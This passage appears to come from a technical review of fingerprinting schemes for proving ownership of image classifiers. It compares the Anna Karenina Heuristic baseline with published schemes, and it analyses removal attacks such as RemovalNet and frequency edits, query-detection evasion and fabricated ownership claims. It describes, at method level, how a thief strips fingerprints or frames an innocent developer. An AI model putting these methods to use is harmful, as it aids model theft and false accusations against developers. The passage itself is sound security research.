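Godinot and colleagues call their baseline the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Good classifiers likewise agree when they are right and tend to differ in their mistakes. The plant-disease firm would find test photographs that its model gets wrong, such as mildewed leaves it labels "rust", and send them unaltered to the rival's model, which would need to return only labels.

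An exact copy repeats every mistake, so the test never clears it. For a model that differs from the target, Godinot and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that a single query clears it:

P(clear) ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

Here α is the target's accuracy, α′ is the suspect's accuracy, and δ is the share of all pictures that the two models label differently.

The proof works by counting. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, the target gets 100 wrong, the suspect gets 80 wrong, and their answers differ on 140.

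1. Some of the 140 disagreements fall on pictures that the target gets right. The suspect gives a different label there, so it must be wrong.
2. The suspect is wrong on only 80 pictures, so at most 80 disagreements are of this kind.
3. The remaining disagreements, at least 60, fall among the 100 pictures that the target gets wrong.

A picture drawn at random from those 100 therefore has at least a 0.60 probability of clearing the suspect, compared with 0.14 for one drawn from all 1,000.

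The bound can be tightened. If the two models never made mistakes on the same picture, they would disagree on 100 + 80 = 180 pictures. Each picture that both models give the same wrong label lowers this total by two, so if they disagree on 140 pictures, they share at most 20 such mistakes. The suspect then differs from the target on at least 80 of the target's 100 mistakes, and the chance of clearing it is at least 0.80. In general, the chance is at least (δ + α′ − α) / (2(1 − α)), which is never lower than the published bound.

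Neither formula depends on whether a model was stolen. An extracted copy with the same accuracy and rate of disagreement as an independent model satisfies the same inequality, so the test may clear both equally often. The proof shows that mistakes are better than random pictures at telling two different models apart. Experiments are needed to show whether stolen models repeat more of the target's mistakes than independent ones do.

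Suppose an owner sends the suspect 20 pictures that the target gets wrong, and accuses it if at least 15 answers (75%) match the target's. Under the published bound, the suspect matches each answer with a probability of at most 0.40. If the answers are independent, its probability of reaching 15 matches is at most 0.16%, or about 1 in 620. With 20 random pictures, each matching with a probability of 0.86, the owner would accuse it 95% of the time. But a copy that repeats 70% of the target's mistakes would reach 15 matches only 42% of the time.

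The figure of 0.16% assumes that the owner draws each picture separately and at random from all the target's mistakes. Real test sets are often less varied. If the 20 pictures show only four plants, photographed five times each, and the suspect classifies all the photographs of a plant the same way, it needs to match on only three of the four plants, and the chance of a false accusation rises to 18%. Some apparent mistakes may also be errors in the test set's labels. If an expert wrongly recorded a leaf with rust as mildew, every good classifier will correctly answer rust, as the target did, and will appear to share its mistake.

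### The baseline against published schemes

Godinot and colleagues used models that earlier teams had trained and released. ModelReuse, the benchmark built to evaluate ModelDiff, has one set of models that identifies 102 kinds of flower (Flower102) and another that identifies 120 breeds of dog (SDog120). SACBench, by Guan and colleagues, uses CIFAR-10. The comparison covered IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and ZestOfLIME. ZestOfLIME, a 2022 scheme, masks parts of a picture, fits a linear model to the answers, and compares the fitted weights.

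AKH had a higher TPR@5% than every published scheme on Flower102 and matched the best on SDog120 and SACBench. These totals mix easy and hard kinds of theft, so the results for each kind are more informative. Every scheme in the table had 100 queries, and random guessing would score about 5%.

| TPR@5% by kind of theft | AKH | SAC | IPGuard | ModelDiff | ZestOfLIME | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
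| Unaltered copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer to another dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 48% |
| Pruning | 91% | 92% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 71% |
| Extraction from probabilities | 78% | 81% | 64% | 59% | 74% | 46% |
| Extraction from labels | 46% | 59% | 12% | 14% | 38% | 7% |
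| Extraction from labels, with adversarial training | 92% | 100% | 2% | 16% | 29% | 6% |

SAC did better than AKH on all three kinds of extraction, by 13 percentage points when the thief saw only labels, so Godinot and colleagues are slightly generous in concluding that AKH matches or surpasses all the earlier schemes. But SAC can also choose pictures that the target misclassifies, and they class it as a negative-sampling scheme, so the table is stronger evidence for using mistakes as queries than for keeping the rest of the scheme simple. The two schemes that depend on adversarial examples, IPGuard and ModelDiff, were barely better than guessing on copies extracted from labels, even though the thief made no further attempt to disguise those copies.

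The number of queries had less effect than the designers' budgets suggest. ZestOfLIME needs between 1,000 and 128,000 queries to reach its advertised performance. When all schemes had the same budget, most stopped improving at about 50 queries on ModelReuse and 100 on SACBench. Because different schemes plateaued at similar points, Godinot and colleagues infer that the best budget depends on the benchmark. The IrisFP experiments plateaued at about 200 queries, which is consistent with this. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition*, a later paper on SAC, reports a high AUC with 50 or even 25 compressed pictures.

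ModelDiff and SAC, which both compare a model's answers with one another, got worse when the number of queries rose from 100 to 400. An owner who uses such a scheme can't assume that a longer test is better. Godinot and colleagues suspect that the similarities among a model's answers grow with the number of pictures, whether the model is stolen or unrelated, which makes the two kinds of model harder to tell apart.

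### Swapping the parts

If the choice of queries matters most, better queries should also improve existing schemes. Godinot and colleagues recombined the parts of the four schemes into about 100 new ones, many of which performed worse than the originals. The most useful change was to start an adversarial search from pictures that the target already misclassified. With the rest of the scheme unchanged, this raised IPGuard's TPR@5% on ModelReuse by about 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 14%.

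In a conference poster, Godinot and colleagues add that the choice of representation makes little difference. They also found that adversarial schemes work better when they start from training pictures, while the others work better with test pictures. Test pictures suit a comparison of mistakes, since a classifier usually makes few mistakes on the pictures it learned from. Even so, a very accurate target may make too few mistakes to compare. If it is right on 99% of 2,000 test photographs, the owner has only 20 mistakes to use.

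### Tests that are too easy

Such a simple method may succeed because shared mistakes are excellent evidence of theft, or because the benchmarks are easy. Godinot and colleagues lean toward the second explanation.

The table supports their first reason. Every published scheme detected all the unaltered, low-precision and fine-tuned copies, and most also detected all the transferred ones. Including these cases raises every scheme's total and hides the differences on extraction. Extraction also takes more work, because the thief has to train a new network, whereas changing the precision of stolen weights takes minutes.

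The second reason is that the stolen and innocent models in SACBench are easy to tell apart by their mistakes. For each pair of models, Godinot and colleagues measured the share of the target's mistakes that the other model did not repeat. Stolen and innocent models formed well-separated groups on this measure, and the distances within the benchmark varied little, which suggests that its models are not very diverse. AKH's match rate estimates this same quantity, so AKH was almost certain to do well there. SAC also uses mistakes, so it had the same advantage on the benchmark, which its own designers built.

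This second criticism applies less well to ModelReuse, where the two groups overlapped considerably. Godinot and colleagues conclude that stolen and innocent pairs are too easy to distinguish in the benchmarks they studied, but their measurements support this mainly for SACBench. On ModelReuse, the easier kinds of theft explain more of the high scores.

A hard test pair would consist of an innocent model and a stolen one that repeat the same share of the original model's mistakes. If the two firms that licensed the same archive of leaf photographs also used the same network design, the second firm's model might repeat 45% of the first one's mistakes. A thief might extract the first firm's model from labels alone, using different photographs and a different design, and get a copy that also repeats 45%. No threshold on the match rate could separate these two models, and more queries would only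 measure the 45% more precisely. The owner would need a different kind of query or representation, and a benchmark of such pairs would show whether the complex schemes provide one.

Innocent models are harder to collect for that benchmark than stolen ones. A researcher can produce stolen models by applying a list of known attacks to a target, which makes the true positive rate easy to estimate. The poster calls estimating the false positive rate intractable by comparison, because no such list covers the models that honest developers might train.

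### The baseline in later papers

Three papers from 2026 compare a new scheme with AKH, and the new scheme has a higher AUC in all three. The IrisFP results are for its mid-sized network.

| Paper | Data | AKH | New scheme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | CIFAR-10 | 0.723 | 0.957 | 0.234 |
| AnaFP | CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.893 | 0.091 |
| AnaFP | Handwritten digits | 0.851 | 0.963 | 0.112 |
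| AnaFP | Protein graphs | 0.854 | 0.926 | 0.072 |
| IrisFP | CIFAR-10 | 0.710 | 0.893 | 0.183 |
| IrisFP | CIFAR-100 | 0.785 | 0.916 | 0.131 |
| IrisFP | Fashion-MNIST | 0.765 | 0.940 | 0.175 |
| IrisFP | Handwritten digits | 0.820 | 0.854 | 0.034 |
| IrisFP | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.051 |
| UniReFP | Pet breeds | 0.861 | 0.889 | 0.028 |

On the pet breeds, *UniReFP* also tested AnaFP, which reached 0.945, and LiteGuard, which reached 0.920. Complex schemes can therefore beat the AKH baseline, sometimes by a wide margin. AKH still did better than several of them. In the AnaFP experiments, it outscored IPGuard on three of the four datasets, including protein graphs, where it scored 0.854 against 0.636.

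The advantage is much smaller for distilled copies, the case closest to extraction. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.596 for AnaFP and 0.592 for AKH. When the thief pruned the model before distilling it, AKH was slightly ahead, with 0.601 against 0.574. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, AKH scored highest of the five methods, at 0.885, on distilled copies of a smaller CIFAR-10 network. AnaFP did have a clear lead on distilled copies of its own CIFAR-10 target, though both methods' error rates would be unacceptable in a dispute. AnaFP caught 80% of the copies and wrongly flagged 22% of independent models, while AKH caught 63% and wrongly flagged 40%.

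All three papers tested their schemes on models their own teams had trained, and none used ModelReuse or SACBench. The teams also overlap, so their results are not independent confirmations. But their benchmarks are demanding in one respect, because the independent image classifiers learned the same task as the target and had many architectures. The new schemes therefore did not win merely by recognising models trained for something else.

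It is unclear which version of the baseline Geng and colleagues ran. They describe AKH as a search for adversarial examples that starts from misclassified pictures, whereas the original sends those pictures unaltered. However, their timings suggest that they may have used the simple version, because AKH took 11 seconds to produce 200 fingerprints, while IPGuard, which does run a search, took 59. IrisFP took about an hour. In the AnaFP experiments, AKH took 20 seconds, about a hundredth of AnaFP's time.

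AnaFP, IrisFP and UniReFP also have an advantage over AKH because they use other trained models to shape or select their queries. An owner with the same models could improve AKH by discarding mistakes that independent classifiers share and keeping those that known copies repeat. SAC already does part of this by selecting pictures that the target and several surrogates all misclassify. None of the three papers includes SAC in its comparisons, and the LiteGuard experiments on image classifiers leave out both SAC and AKH. The newer schemes have therefore outperformed the simplest way of using shared mistakes, but they have not been compared with SAC, the version that did best on extracted copies in Godinot and colleagues' tests.

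## What can a thief do to weaken a fingerprint?

Most of the stolen models in experiments so far are copies that researchers altered with standard techniques. Yang and colleagues list fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and adversarial training as common ways to evade an ownership test. Developers also use all four for legitimate purposes, such as adapting a model to new pictures or fitting it onto a cheaper machine, and any damage to the fingerprint is a side effect.

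A fingerprint that survives such changes may still fail against a thief who is trying to remove it. Suppose 1,000 possible alterations would leave a leaf classifier accurate, and the fingerprint survives 990 of them. A researcher who tries a few at random will nearly always find the fingerprint intact, but a thief can search for one of the other ten. The thief doesn't need the owner's fingerprint pictures, because a copy that behaves as differently from the target as its accuracy allows will probably differ on those pictures too.

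### Altering the weights

*REMOVALNET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented an early attack of this kind. The thief has the stolen weights and a small set of pictures, but knows neither the fingerprinting scheme nor the owner's queries. The thief trains the stolen model further so that it still assigns the same labels as the target, while its internal representations and class scores move away from the target's.

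The RemovalNet paper evaluated its method on six classification tasks from five image collections. The ownership tests were IPGuard, ModelDiff, ZestOfLIME and DeepJudge. DeepJudge compares the models' inner layers, so it needs white-box access. On every task, the tests identified all ten copies after fine-tuning, pruning or distillation, and none of the ten after RemovalNet. The table gives the average results for IPGuard when the thief had a small part of the original training data.

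| Task | Accuracy, target → RemovalNet copy | Match rate, fine-tuned copy | Match rate, RemovalNet copy | Match rate, independent model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% → 87.2% | 89% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| Traffic signs | 92.3% → 91.9% | 86% | 25% | 24% | 47% |
| Skin lesions | 98.8% → 97.3% | 90% | 16% | 4% | 41% |
| Faces: gender | 97.7% → 94.2% | 98% | 30% | 4% | 41% |
| Faces: smiling | 92.5% → 90.7% | 98% | 22% | 2% | 41% |
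| ImageNet | 71.1% → 69.4% | 82% | 0.3% | 0% | 20% |

"None of the ten" overstates the result. On skin lesions and both face tasks, the RemovalNet copies still matched far more of the fingerprint than independent models did, and a threshold of about 10% would have caught most of them. Yao and colleagues set each threshold from separate reference models, which put it far above the independent models' average on these tasks. On traffic signs and ImageNet, no threshold would have helped IPGuard much.

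The thief can also use similar pictures from elsewhere instead of the original training data. The stolen model's accuracy then depends on how similar they are. On skin lesions, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 94.4%, nearly five times as many errors. When Yao and colleagues cut the thief's data to 750 pictures of skin lesions or 400 of faces, RemovalNet still evaded the tests at a comparable accuracy.

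Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection*, describe an attack that needs no pictures, no training and almost no computation. The weights of an image network's filters form small grids of numbers. Each grid is a sum of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, much as a sound is a mix of low and high notes. Overwriting the rapidly varying part usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but it shifts the decision boundary and changes weights throughout the layer.

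They compared this attack with ordinary alterations on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 88.3% accuracy. Two of the fingerprints in the table are new here. One uses DeepFool, a method that finds a short route to the decision boundary, and the other compares the weights of the network's early layers.

| Similarity to the target's fingerprint | After pruning 60% of weights | After fine-tuning | After the mildest frequency change | After the strongest frequency change |
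|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 95% | 80% | 72% | 39% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 81% | 78% | 52% |
| Universal perturbations | 85% | 83% | 46% | 45% |
| Early-layer weights | 100% | 100% | 83% | 47% |
| *Accuracy of the copy* | *88.4%* | *89.3%* | *88.0%* | *87.6%* |

These figures measure how similar a copy's fingerprint is to the target's, not how many copies the test catches, though Zhang and colleagues also call them recognition rates. Whether a copy that scores 39% would pass as independent depends on the threshold. IPGuard's threshold on CIFAR-10 was 25% in the RemovalNet experiments, and no independent model matched more than 9% in Cao and colleagues' original experiments. An owner who used either figure as the threshold would still flag this copy. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for independent models on the four older fingerprints, so they show that the attack weakens these fingerprints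 but not that the thief would escape detection.

The proposed defence takes the fingerprint from the smooth and middle patterns in an early layer, which the attack does not change. The owner combines this fingerprint with a random projection tied to the owner's identity and registers the result with a trusted third party. In a dispute, the third party computes the same quantity for the suspect model and compares the two.

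The similarity stayed at 100% after the frequency attack and above 97% after pruning and fine-tuning, while two independent models scored 6% and 3%. The frequency attack didn't lower the similarity because the fingerprint leaves out the part that the attack overwrites. When Zhang and colleagues included that part, the similarity fell to 49%.

The defence was also tested against a thief who knows how it works but only overwrites patterns at random. To push the similarity below 50%, the thief had to change 40% of the patterns, which reduced accuracy to 31.7%. This test is weak evidence of security, because a real thief would choose the changes more carefully and could retrain the model afterwards to recover accuracy. The defence also requires access to the suspect model's weights, and it can't recognise an extracted copy, because its weights are new.

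### Retraining on the copy's own answers

A thief who has no suitable pictures can recover some from the stolen model. *IPRemover* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs training data from the model and uses it to produce a new model, without outside data. In effect, the thief carries out an extraction attack on a model they already have, with no limit on queries. This takes more computing than editing the weights, because the thief has to generate the data as well as train on it.

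Zong and colleagues report that the attack defeats leading fingerprints and watermarks. *Detecting Generative Model Inversion Attacks for Protecting Intellectual Property* accepts that finding and proposes detecting the attack instead.

### Interfering with the test

A thief can also leave the stolen model unchanged and interfere with the owner's queries. Jiang and colleagues class this as a weaker attack than removal, since the fingerprint stays in the model. They add that thieves who try to recognise the queries usually need to know how the owner makes them.

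*Mitigating Query-based Neural Network Fingerprinting via Data Augmentation*, by Wang, Qiu and colleagues, proposes weakening fingerprints by slightly distorting every incoming picture before the model classifies it. An ordinary photograph usually keeps its label after a small distortion, but a picture close to the decision boundary may not. The thief can also restrict the model's outputs, for example by returning only labels, which rules out any test that needs probabilities.

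Language models give a thief more room to do this because their outputs are longer. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to ten fingerprinting schemes. The attacks made all fingerprint queries fail for eight schemes, 94% of them for the ninth and 65% for the tenth, with little loss of the models' usefulness.

The thief can instead try to pick out the owner's queries and treat only those differently. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on image classifiers, but it studies integrity fingerprints, not ownership fingerprints. An integrity fingerprint lets an owner who pays another company to run a model check whether that company has tampered with it. The model's answers to the owner's queries should change when the model changes, whereas with an ownership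 fingerprint they should stay the same. In both cases, though, a dishonest host benefits from recognising the queries.

Hoque and colleagues trained detectors on five integrity schemes, with three network designs and three image datasets. The detectors use the model's outputs and internal representations for each query, so they add little computation.

| What the host knows | Fingerprint queries recognised | Ordinary pictures wrongly flagged |
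|---|---|---|
| Which scheme the owner uses | 96–100% | 0–5% |
| Only that it is one of the five | 91–100% | 3% |
| Only the other four schemes | 54–100% | 3–4% |

The ranges are averages for the five schemes. In the last row, the host recognised at least 98% of the queries for three schemes that use similar gradient searches, but only 66% and 54% for the other two.

IrisFP places pictures near a point where many boundaries meet, an idea Geng and colleagues took from two of the five schemes. When the host knew the scheme, it recognised at least 99.9% of the queries from each of these two, with practically no false alarms. A thief could probably recognise IrisFP's pictures too, because few ordinary photographs would produce the nearly even spread of probabilities that these pictures do, but Hoque and colleagues did not test IrisFP.

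They also prove that a sensitive query can't be perfectly hidden. Let Δ be the share of fingerprint queries whose labels change after tampering, minus the same share for ordinary pictures. The best possible detector then has a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on fingerprint queries and on ordinary pictures) of at least

(1 + Δ) / 2

The proof also applies to ownership tests if the thief compares the stolen model with an independent one. In the earlier 1,000-picture example, an independent model disagreed with the target on at least 60% of the target's mistakes but on only 14% of all pictures. Δ is then at least 0.46, so a thief could detect queries that use these mistakes with a balanced accuracy of at least 73%. However, the thief would also flag 14% of customers' pictures, and a thief who already has a good independent model has little need for the stolen one.

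### How owners can respond

Keeping the queries secret, as Geng and colleagues assume owners will, helps against a thief who tries to overwrite particular answers. In *FIT-Print* (2025), the owner uses test inputs whose outputs encode a registered string of bits. A thief who knew the string but not the inputs tried to make the model unlearn it. This changed only 14.9% of the bits, and the test still identified every copy. Secrecy did not stop RemovalNet, however, because that attack never used the owner's queries.

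Replacing the queries regularly should help if a thief has seen the old ones, for instance in an earlier dispute, but it offers little protection against a filter that recognises the fingerprinting scheme. Hoque and colleagues' detectors still worked on newly generated fingerprints that were not used in training.

More natural queries are harder to recognise, but they may also be less informative. When Hoque and colleagues made one integrity scheme use less unusual-looking queries, the share recognised fell from 95% to 72%, and the share that revealed tampering fell from 27% to 18%. They also designed a scheme called MAZE, whose queries were meant to look more like ordinary inputs. The host recognised 60% of them, or 76% after excluding those that MAZE had failed to alter. But the altered queries revealed tampering only 7.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for ordinary pictures.

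AKH already tests ownership by comparing models' mistakes on unaltered photographs, which contain no traces of a search. It might also resist RemovalNet, because that attack preserves the copy's accuracy by training it on the target's labels, including the wrong ones. Neither removal study tested AKH.

The third response, calibrating the test on altered copies, has experimental support, but only against general alterations. IrisFP's calibration set includes adversarially trained copies. For a second network design, MobileNet-V2, its AUC on such copies was 0.978 with CIFAR-10 but 0.577 with handwritten digits. The test can therefore fail even on a kind of alteration that the owner has prepared for. Owners could add copies made with RemovalNet to the calibration set, but Geng and colleagues did not try this.

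Yao and colleagues tried a different countermeasure, which compares how well two models withstand adversarial examples. A copy should resemble the target on this measure, but on CIFAR-10 the RemovalNet copies differed from the target more than independent models did under two of three attacks, and about as much under the third.

### The cost of removal

A thief doesn't need removal to be free, only cheaper than building a model honestly. Stealing pays if

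cost of theft + cost of removal + value of lost accuracy < cost of honest training

where the last term includes collecting and labelling the data. A fingerprint can deter a thief by raising the second and third terms, so a study of removal should compare both with the cost of honest training. Yao and colleagues instead compare RemovalNet with an extraction attack and find that it saves 50–85% of the computing. They count training rounds, and a round of RemovalNet involves extra work, so the true saving is smaller.

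Their settings still allow a rough comparison with honest training. RemovalNet runs for 1,000 rounds of 128 pictures each, which equals about 2.6 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. In the LiteGuard experiments, training a classifier on the equally large CIFAR-100 took at least 600 passes. Even if a RemovalNet round takes ten times as much computing as an ordinary training round, removal would take only about 4% as much as those 600 passes.

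A thief can save even more on data. If an expert charges $2 to label a leaf photograph, 50,000 labels cost $100,000. A thief with only 5,000 photographs can use the stolen model to label them. The frequency attack needs no photographs. At its strongest setting, it reduced accuracy by between 0.1 and 4 percentage points, depending on the network and the pictures, and it may not weaken the fingerprint enough to avoid detection.

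Lost accuracy can matter more than either saving. On skin lesions, independent models trained on the full data reached 98.6% accuracy, while the RemovalNet copies made with outside pictures reached 94.4%. A thief who wanted to sell a diagnostic service would probably need better data to close that gap, and getting it would reduce what the theft saved.

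## How can a fingerprint accuse an innocent developer?

A fingerprint test can also fail by flagging an independent model, which may draw its developer into a lawsuit over a theft that never happened. This can happen because two unrelated models happen to agree on the test inputs, or because a dishonest accuser chose inputs on which they were bound to agree.

### Few copies among many suspects

Suppose the plant-disease firm tests 1,000 rival services, 10 of which are copies of its classifier. The test detects 95% of copies and has a false positive rate of 5%. On average it flags 9.5 copies and 49.5 of the 990 independent models, so only about 16% of the firm's accusations are right.

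For 95% of the accusations to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. To show that rate with 95% confidence, a researcher would have to test about 6,000 independent models without a false alarm. The AnaFP experiments, which were among the larger ones, used 120.

An accusation is more likely to be right if the firm tests only services it already has reason to suspect. If half of those are copies, 95% of the accusations made with the same test will be right. A second test also helps if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, both tests would flag about 9 copies and 2.5 independent models, so 78% of the accusations would be right. But the errors of two fingerprint tests are probably related, since both may well flag a model that resembles the target for an innocent reason.

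### Why unrelated models agree

If two firms train classifiers on the same archive, and it mislabels 200 mildewed leaves as rust, both classifiers may repeat the mistake. A shared architecture can have a similar effect, because networks of the same design tend to learn the same features and misclassify the same leaves.

Pretrained weights are harder to account for. Many developers start from a public network already trained on ImageNet and adapt it to their own pictures. Two classifiers built from the same public network can inherit its weaknesses and may even have similar weights, although neither developer copied the other.

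In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues show how often fingerprinting tests can wrongly report theft even when the accuser is honest. They took four classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, made 12 copies of each, and compared each original with the 36 copies of the other three. None of these 144 comparisons paired an original with its own copy, yet IPGuard reported theft in 30.6% of them and SAC in 39.6%. ModelDiff, MetaV and ZestOfLIME did so in 4% to 8%. A rival team ran these tests, so better settings might have lowered the rates. Still, SAC's designers had reported that it perfectly separated stolen models from independent ones in their own tests.

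### False alarms in dataset inference

Dataset inference looks for traces of the owner's training data. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues found in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that it often fails to clear a developer who used different data.

Szyller and colleagues first noticed a weakness in the original evaluation. Its innocent model had learned from the same public pictures that the owner used to train the scoring network, so the network had already seen examples of what it was supposed to judge innocent. The researchers instead split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at random, with the owner training on one half and an innocent rival on the other. They did the same with CIFAR-100, and the owner revealed ten private pictures in each test.

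| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 87% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Innocent rival, trained on the other half | 87% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| Innocent model trained on the public pictures | 64% | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The rival had trained on neither the owner's private pictures nor the public ones, so the test should have found no difference between the two sets. When the owner revealed up to 100 pictures instead of ten, the test gave its wrong answer with higher confidence.

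Szyller and colleagues also analysed the simplified linear classifier that Maini and colleagues had used to justify the method. For pictures with a weak signal and a lot of noise, they derived a lower bound on the probability of a false alarm:

P(false alarm) > 1 − Φ(√(kD / 8m))

Here k is the number of pictures the owner reveals, m is the size of the owner's training set, D is the number of features that are pure noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 50,000 and D = 10, the bound is 49% for ten revealed pictures and 31% for 10,000. Even revealing the entire training set would leave a 13% chance of a false alarm. A larger D would lower the bound, but it would also reduce the classifier's accuracy, to at most about 62% at D = 1,000.

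A second proof, for deeper networks, relies on the idea that models trained on the same kind of data have similar margins on average. The same reasoning implies that the owner's model should respond similarly to its training pictures and to new ones. The experiment contradicts this, so the measured false alarms are better evidence than the proof.

Szyller and colleagues tried two repairs, and both failed. They gave the scoring network more data, including some of the rival's, and then doubled its number of layers. The innocent rival's p-value was still 10⁻¹¹ after the first change and 10⁻⁷ after the second. A thief who took the owner's whole CIFAR-10 training set and used adversarial training got a p-value of 0.15, which is too high to support an accusation, though the thief's model lost six points of accuracy.

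Developers can easily end up with the same kind of data. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two firms that buy synthetic financial records from the same vendor, which generates a separate dataset for each client from the same distribution.

### Pictures chosen to incriminate

All these errors occur even when the owner follows the rules. An accuser who cheats can do much more damage, because in most schemes the accuser supplies the test inputs.

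Registration stops the simplest fraud, in which the accuser takes a fingerprint from a rival's finished model and claims to have had it first. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a fraud that works even with registration. Before the rival's model exists, the accuser trains a real model and registers it with a set of altered pictures and their expected labels. The accuser has chosen the pictures so that almost any model for the same task will give those labels.

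The method reverses the search for conferrable examples, which should not fool independent models. The dishonest accuser trains several such models and looks for pictures that fool them too, by maximising

L(A(x), y) + Σ β · L(F(x), y)

where A is the accuser's model, F runs over the independent models, y is the picture's true label, L measures how badly a model misclassifies the picture, and β is one divided by the number of independent models. The accuser then records the wrong labels as the expected answers. For schemes that require a particular wrong label, the accuser instead minimises the same sum with that label as y.

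Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six schemes, with 100 pictures in each claim. The thresholds in such tests come from honest pictures. A strict verifier uses the lowest score of any known copy, and a moderate one averages the scores of known copies and independent models. These are the CIFAR-10 results when the accuser and the innocent developer used different data and different architectures:

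| Scheme | Independent models' highest score, honest pictures | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score, dishonest pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger images (Adi and colleagues) | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled watermarks | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Blind watermark | 23.0% | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Conferrable examples | 28.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
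| Dataset inference | 90.0% | 81.4% | 72.8% | 100% |

The blind watermark uses trigger pictures that look like ordinary ones. DAWN gives false answers to a small share of customers' queries so that an extracted copy learns those answers. The scores are match rates, except those for dataset inference, which measure the gap between private and public pictures.

At the moderate threshold, the false claim succeeded against all six schemes, on both CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Liu and colleagues write that the strict threshold stopped it only for the blind watermark, but their figures show that it also failed for DAWN, where the innocent model scored 69.3%, below the strict threshold of 76%. For dataset inference, an innocent model scored higher than the copies even when the accuser had not manipulated the pictures.

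Innocent developers were easier to incriminate when their models had more in common with the accuser's. For entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10, the innocent model's score rose from 69% to 78% when it shared the accuser's training data, and to 100% when it shared the architecture.

Liu and colleagues also falsely claimed ownership of the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, which identifies features of faces, without knowing its architecture or training data. The model matched about 68% of their pictures, which exceeded even the strict threshold for every scheme. Some of those thresholds were very low, however. The strict threshold for entangled watermarks was only 2%, because known copies had kept almost none of the mark.

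The fraud is also quick. On CIFAR-10, making the pictures took about 14 minutes and training ten independent models took about three hours. The accuser's model can be less accurate than the victim's, since one with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86% accuracy at the moderate threshold. However, the accuser needs data similar to the victim's, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer.

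The experiment did not include IPGuard or MetaV, but Liu and colleagues expect the same approach to work on both. A dishonest accuser could also exploit Geng and colleagues' IrisFP by choosing the models used to calculate its thresholds so that the thresholds come out low. Liu and colleagues argue that the verifier should instead set one threshold for all claims before receiving any.

### Fixing the answer in advance

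Shao and colleagues argue that false claims arise because most fingerprints accept whatever outputs the target gives. They first extended the false-claim attack to ModelDiff, ZestOfLIME and SAC, which compare patterns of outputs instead of wrong labels. In their attack, the accuser makes pictures so easy that every competent model classifies them correctly with high confidence, which makes the patterns look alike.

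They conclude that all three methods are vulnerable, but their measurements clearly support this only for ModelDiff. On dog breeds, the attack reduced an independent model's average distance from the target from 0.131 to 0.093, below the copies' average of 0.108. With ZestOfLIME, the independent models remained 20% to 36% further from the target than the copies did. SAC's distances barely changed, and on dog breeds it could hardly tell independent models from copies even before the attack.

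FIT-Print's defence is to make the owner commit to a particular answer. The owner registers a string of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo, and then alters a set of pictures until the target's outputs spell out that string. In the version called FIT-ModelDiff, each bit comes from a pair of pictures, one original and one altered:

vᵢ = similarity(output for altered picture, output for original) − cos(π/8)

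A positive value gives a bit of 1 and a negative value gives −1. Since cos(π/8) is about 0.92, the bit is 1 if the alteration hardly changes the output and −1 if the change is larger. A second version, FIT-LIME, covers up parts of a picture and derives each bit from how much one part affects the model's uncertainty.

The verifier declares a suspect a copy if at most 31.6% of its 256 bits are wrong, which allows up to 80 errors. If an independent model's bits were fair coin tosses, the chance of declaring it a copy would be below one in a billion. In the experiments, both versions recognised all 48 copies and raised no false alarm in the 144 comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.1%, at 95% confidence, or about 20 false accusations in the market of 1,000 services.

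However, an independent model's bits don't always behave like fair coin tosses. When services returned only labels, independent models got an average of 36.9% of the FIT-ModelDiff bits wrong, rather than 50%. If each bit were wrong with that probability, independently of the others, about 3.5% of independent models would be wrongly flagged as stolen. Shao and colleagues observed no false alarms in this setting, but the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply to it.

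The calculation also doesn't cover a dishonest accuser. Shao and colleagues tried one such attack, in which the accuser also optimises the pictures on independent models, and it failed. But from the paper's description, FIT-ModelDiff seems vulnerable to a simpler attack. An accuser could register a string of 256 ones and leave every picture unaltered. Every model that adds no randomness would then match the whole string, because it gives the same output for the same picture.

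A verifier could close this loophole by drawing the string itself, with equal numbers of 1 and −1. The accuser would still match the 128 ones automatically and would need only 48 of the other 128 bits to pass. Matching those bits requires alterations that change most models' outputs, as Liu and colleagues' pictures do, so the verifier would also have to check how the accuser made the pictures. FIT-LIME has no equally obvious shortcut, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge having no formal proof against false claims for either version.

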